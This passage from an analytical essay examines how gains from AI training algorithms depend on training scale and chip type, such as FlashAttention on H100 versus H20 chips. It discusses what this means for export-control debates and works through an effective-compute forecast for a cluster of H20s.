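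That reconstruction extends small experiments by about five orders of magnitude in compute. Changing the difference between the exponents by 25% moves the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860, even if the curves still agree with the experiments at 10¹⁶ operations. The two changes remain the largest part throughout that range, so this result is firmer than the total. (The remaining gap to 22,000 may also be wider than it looks. The 3,360 covers 2012 to 2023, while the 22,000 starts in 2014. At the 2024 paper's rate of about 2.8 a year, eleven years would give about 93,000.)

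A gain that grows with scale also makes the rate of progress depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models with the same design. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A forecaster who extrapolates the 63% rate would predict rapid algorithmic progress even though the models' algorithms aren't changing.

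### Short of chips, and on different chips

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM depends on the size of the training run, regardless of the chip. FlashAttention's time-based gain varies by chip and is 5.7 on the A100 but an estimated 1.1 to 2.4 on the H20. The gain from a mixture of experts may depend on both run size and chip, because it seems to help most in large models and its experts exchange data over the links between chips.

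A country under export controls can face both problems at once. Suppose one developer has 100,000 H100s and another has 20,000 H20s. The first has 33 times as much compute, measured by peak 16-bit rate. If the gain from a new method grew with scale as the transformer's did, it would be 2.7 times smaller for the second developer, so a method that gave the first a 10-fold gain would give the second a 3.7-fold gain.

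The H20 also needs its own estimate of any kernel gain. A forecaster who applied the A100's gain of 5.7 to the H20's speed with standard attention would overstate the new speed of attention by a factor of 2.4 to 5.2. But utilisation measured on the H20 with FlashAttention running already reflects the smaller gain, so correcting it again would count that difference against the second developer twice.

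### The dispute over export controls

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware may slow progress in language models but can't prevent every gain from better algorithms. They base this on a combined gain of up to 3.5x in small nanoGPT models and on DeepSeek's success with V3. They therefore argue that governments should watch algorithmic research as well as chips.

The nanoGPT tests support a narrow version of the claim. Layer normalisation and rotary embedding help models that almost anyone could afford to train. The 3.5 figure counts operations, so FlashAttention adds essentially nothing to it. The tests didn't include a restricted chip. They also covered only existing inventions, so they can't show how many more of this kind remain to be found. Gundlach's team got only 1.33 to 2.7 from four similar changes, using a different baseline.

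DeepSeek-V3 is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of its saving in operations came from a mixture of experts, which Sanderson's team classify as an advance whose benefits appear at high compute. DeepSeek also had about 2,000 chips as fast at arithmetic as the H100, so the case shows only that slower links between chips didn't stop a capable developer. It provides little evidence about a developer with a hundredth of the compute.

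In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations and examined how much compute researchers needed to develop them. He found that many might have been possible even under strict compute caps. This is better evidence about invention than the nanoGPT tests because it covers many more methods. But inventing a method can take much less compute than benefiting from it. The transformer is an example on Gundlach's figures, since its advantage over the LSTM keeps growing far beyond the scale of a first experiment.

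A cap might also make such methods harder to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues note that an algorithm could do worse than its predecessor in small tests but better in large ones, so researchers without much compute would discard it. They infer that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. That inference relies mainly on one architecture change and a long extrapolation, and the next important method may not behave the same way. It also applies more to a worldwide limit than to export controls on one country, whose researchers can read about methods that others have tested at scale.

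A developer that moves from NVIDIA's chips to Huawei's loses speed, but it can recover most of that speed by refitting its kernels. This loss doesn't arise with the H800 or H20. Controls that push developers onto unfamiliar chips therefore delay them by the time the refitting takes, while a shortage of chips lasts as long as the controls work.

Together, the studies make it unlikely that hardware controls would stop algorithmic progress, but they don't show that controls would have little effect. The known efficiency gains at small scale multiply to less than 100-fold over about a decade. If the larger gains require large training runs, a developer with few chips would fall behind in software as well as hardware.

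### A forecast adjusted for the chip

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how much FlashAttention-3 would speed up training on H20s but has measurements only from the H100. The H100 speedups over FlashAttention-2 given earlier suggest a source-chip gain of about 1.7x for the forward and backward passes combined.

The transfer ratio depends on how well FlashAttention-2 uses the H20. FlashAttention-2 reached about 350 TFLOP/s on the H100, more than twice the H20's peak, so it may keep the H20's slower matrix units fairly busy. If it uses them as well as FlashAttention-3 does, FlashAttention-3 is no faster on the H20 and the transfer ratio is about 0.6. If it leaves the same share of them idle as on the H100, the ratio is 1.0.

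Attention's share of the running time is uncertain for the same reason. In a model with a width of 8,192, a causal mask and texts of 8,000 tokens, attention makes up about 8% of the operations. It would take 8% of the time if it ran as efficiently as the rest of the model, and 14% if it ran half as fast per operation. Low shares therefore go with low transfer ratios, and Amdahl's law gives the gain for the whole run from each pair.

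| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer ratio | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Gain in attention on the H20 | 1.02 | 1.36 | 1.70 |
| Attention's share of time, 8,000 tokens | 8% | 11% | 14% |
| Gain for the whole run | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| Attention's share of time, 128,000 tokens | 57% | 65% | 72% |
| Gain for the whole run | 1.01 | 1.21 | 1.42 |

With the old kernel, 10,000 H20s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation could perform 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations. At 8,000 tokens, the new kernel raises this to between 4.6 and 4.9 × 10²⁴. The forecaster can then multiply by 2.7 for a year of algorithmic progress, because that factor is based on operation counts and excludes kernel gains. This gives a middle estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁵ for effective compute. Using the H100's kernel gain of 1.7 for the whole run would have given 2.1 × 10²⁵, about 65% too high.

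The range for algorithmic progress, from 1.8 to 6.4, widens the interval to between 0.8 and 3.1 × 10²⁵. It accounts for nearly all of the interval's width, and the rate may also be lower for a run of this size than for the largest ones. Testing the kernel on an H20 would hardly narrow the forecast at ordinary text lengths, but it would be worth doing at 128,000 tokens, where the kernel alone could change the result by 40%.
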